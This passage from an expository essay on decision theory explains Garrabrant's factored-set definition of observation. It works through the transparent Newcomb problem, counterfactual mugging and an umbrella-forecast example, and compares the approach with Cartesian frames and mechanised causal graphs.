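In this sense, an agent can observe E even if E doesn't happen. The conditions mean that the agent can safely choose as if E will happen, because the choice can't affect whether E happens and makes no difference if it doesn't. Observing is therefore broader than seeing. For example, a voter who cares only about who wins observes that the other votes are tied, because one vote has no effect on whether the others tie and doesn't change the winner if they don't.

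The transparent Newcomb problem has three binary factors: what the person would do with a full box, what they would do with an empty one, and whether the predictor is right. Whether the box is full depends on the first and third factors, so the person's options for a full box are in the history of the event that it is full, and the first condition fails. The second condition holds because when the box is empty, the payoff depends only on what the person does with it.

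The predictor does not consider what the person would do on seeing an empty box, so that choice is structurally independent of whether the box is empty. The choice also has no effect on the payoff when the box is full. The person therefore observes the event that the box is empty, but not the event that it is full. This agrees with the best policy, which is to take both boxes when the second is empty, as the usual reasoning recommends, but to leave the extra $1,000 when it is full.

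Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, breaks the second condition instead. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands on tails, the predictor asks the person for $100. If it lands on heads, the predictor pays the person $10,000, but only if they would have paid on tails. With a perfect predictor, the expected value is $4,950 for a policy of paying and $0 for a policy of refusing, but someone who has already seen tails loses $100 by paying.

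The two factors are the coin and whether the person would pay.

| Event | Agent's options | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box is full | What to do with a full box | Fails | Holds |
| The box is empty | What to do with an empty box | Holds | Holds |
| The coin lands on tails | Whether to pay if asked | Holds | Fails |

The coin toss does not depend on the person's policy, so the first condition holds. But the payoff on heads depends on whether the person would have paid, a choice the person never makes in that case. An ordinary influence diagram therefore fails even though there is no cycle. A decision-rule node would supply the payoff's missing parent.

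Garrabrant told Filan that apparent loops in such problems often come from confusing a variable with an abstract copy of it. An agent that sees a prediction of itself can't be seeing its whole computation, because the prediction is only one part of that computation, and the agent might react to it by doing the opposite. In the factored set for the transparent boxes, what the person would do with a full box comes strictly before the box's contents in structural time, and the contents come strictly before the actual choice.

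### Why an ordinary information link passes

Garrabrant also defines what it means to observe a variable X, such as a forecast with several possible values. The agent's options as a whole must be structurally independent of X. The options must also be divisible into parts, one for each value x, so that the part for x is structurally independent of what the agent cares about given that X is not x.

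The umbrella model meets this definition. The agent's options are the factors D₁ and D₀, which determine what it does after a rain forecast and after a dry one. The forecast's history is {W, F₁, F₀}, the factors for the weather and the forecast. It contains neither D₁ nor D₀, so the first requirement holds.

For the second, let D₁ be the part for a rain forecast and D₀ the part for a dry one. Suppose the forecast is not for rain. This event restricts only W, F₁ and F₀, and when it holds, W and D₀ determine the payoff. The payoff's history is therefore contained in {W, F₁, F₀, D₀}, which is disjoint from the history of D₁, still {D₁}. The same argument with the forecasts swapped applies to D₀, which completes the proof.

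The proof works for any finite influence diagram with one decision, if the agent has one factor for each combination of things it may observe. Since the graph has no cycles, the decision can't be an ancestor of its own observations, so their histories contain none of the agent's factors. The factor for a given combination is used only when the agent observes that combination, so otherwise it affects nothing in the diagram. Both predictors, however, use the agent's factors outside the decision node, one to fill a box and the other to set a payment after heads.

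The proof also depends on how we factor the agent's policy. If we merge D₁ and D₀ into a single factor with four answers, every non-constant part of the options has that factor as its history, and so does the payoff given either forecast. The merged agent then fails the definition, although it has the same four pure policies and receives the same forecast.

### Tables of options and states

Before factored sets, Garrabrant had developed another way of separating an agent from its surroundings. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a Cartesian frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a function that gives an outcome for each pair. A finite frame is a table, such as this one for the umbrella, with payoffs as outcomes:

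| Policy | Rain, rain forecast | Rain, dry forecast | Dry, rain forecast | Dry, dry forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Follow the forecast | 70 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 70 | 100 | 80 |
| Never take | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The rows and columns can be the two factors of a factored set with 16 points, and the entries then give the function from points to outcomes. Garrabrant therefore describes a two-factor model as in effect a Cartesian frame, except that it does not record which factor is the agent. Exchanging the rows and columns gives what *Cartesian Frames* calls the dual frame, in which the weather and forecast are the options and the policy is the state of the environment. Both frames correspond to the same factored set model. (The match needs at least two rows and two columns, because a factor must have more than one possible answer.)

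With three factors, a model can also represent an agent inside a larger agent. If the factors are D₁, D₀ and the environment, then D₁ alone is a subagent that acts only after a rain forecast, and D₁ and D₀ together form the whole agent.

A frame treats every row as compatible with every column, so the choice of columns matters. *Cartesian Frames* illustrates the original Newcomb problem with columns for whether the opaque box contains money, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. If the columns are instead whether the predictor is right, the table includes the influence of the choice on the box's contents, which the first table leaves out. Taking one box then pays $1 million if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong, while taking both pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, so neither row is always better.

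### Rules that respond and options that are free

A mechanised graph uses the same kind of arrow for the forecast and for the transparent box, so the graph alone doesn't determine how an agent should use what it sees. MacDermott and colleagues show that different decision theories correspond to different queries on the same graph. Evidential decision theory conditions on the choice and on the full box, while causal decision theory intervenes on the choice given the full box, and each recommends taking both boxes. Functional decision theory intervenes on the decision rule without conditioning on the box, and recommends taking one box.

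When an agent observes a variable in Garrabrant's sense, the observation can't cause this disagreement. The agent can optimize its choice for each value separately and still end up with a best policy, as with the umbrella.

However, Garrabrant's definition doesn't allow for degrees of observation. If the predictor were right only half the time, the box would be statistically independent of the policy, and the best policy would be to take both boxes. Under the definition, the person would still not observe the full box, because histories don't depend on probabilities. Garrabrant suggests that agents might adopt such independences as simplifying assumptions even when they are only approximately true, but he gives no measure of how wrong an assumption may be.

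Mechanised graphs don't specify what counts as a mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that we can write the mouse's causal model with or without designated mechanisms, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm for detecting agents finds one only when the mechanisms are designated. MacDermott and colleagues raise another problem, which arises when agents share source code. Changing one agent's rule might mean changing it for that agent alone or for every copy, and there is no formal theory of interventions that change every copy.

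No published work seems to combine the two repairs. Kenton and colleagues come closest. They remark that their account of agency fits Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, since the arrows into a decision rule come from the mechanisms of later variables. But they do not use factored sets or his definition of observation.

One way to combine them would be to add factors for the tables that might vary. In the umbrella example, a new factor could determine whether the forecast is 55 or 80 percent accurate, with the agent always following the best policy. The forecast and the agent's response to a dry forecast then both depend on this factor, so the first condition fails, although nobody is predicting the agent. Conditioning on the accuracy, as Hammond and colleagues condition on mechanisms, removes the overlap. But the agent's policy is then constant,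 and a constant is structurally independent of everything, so the agent would count as observing even the weather. Garrabrant's definition requires options that are still open, but in a mechanised graph with an optimal agent, the rest of the model determines the policy.
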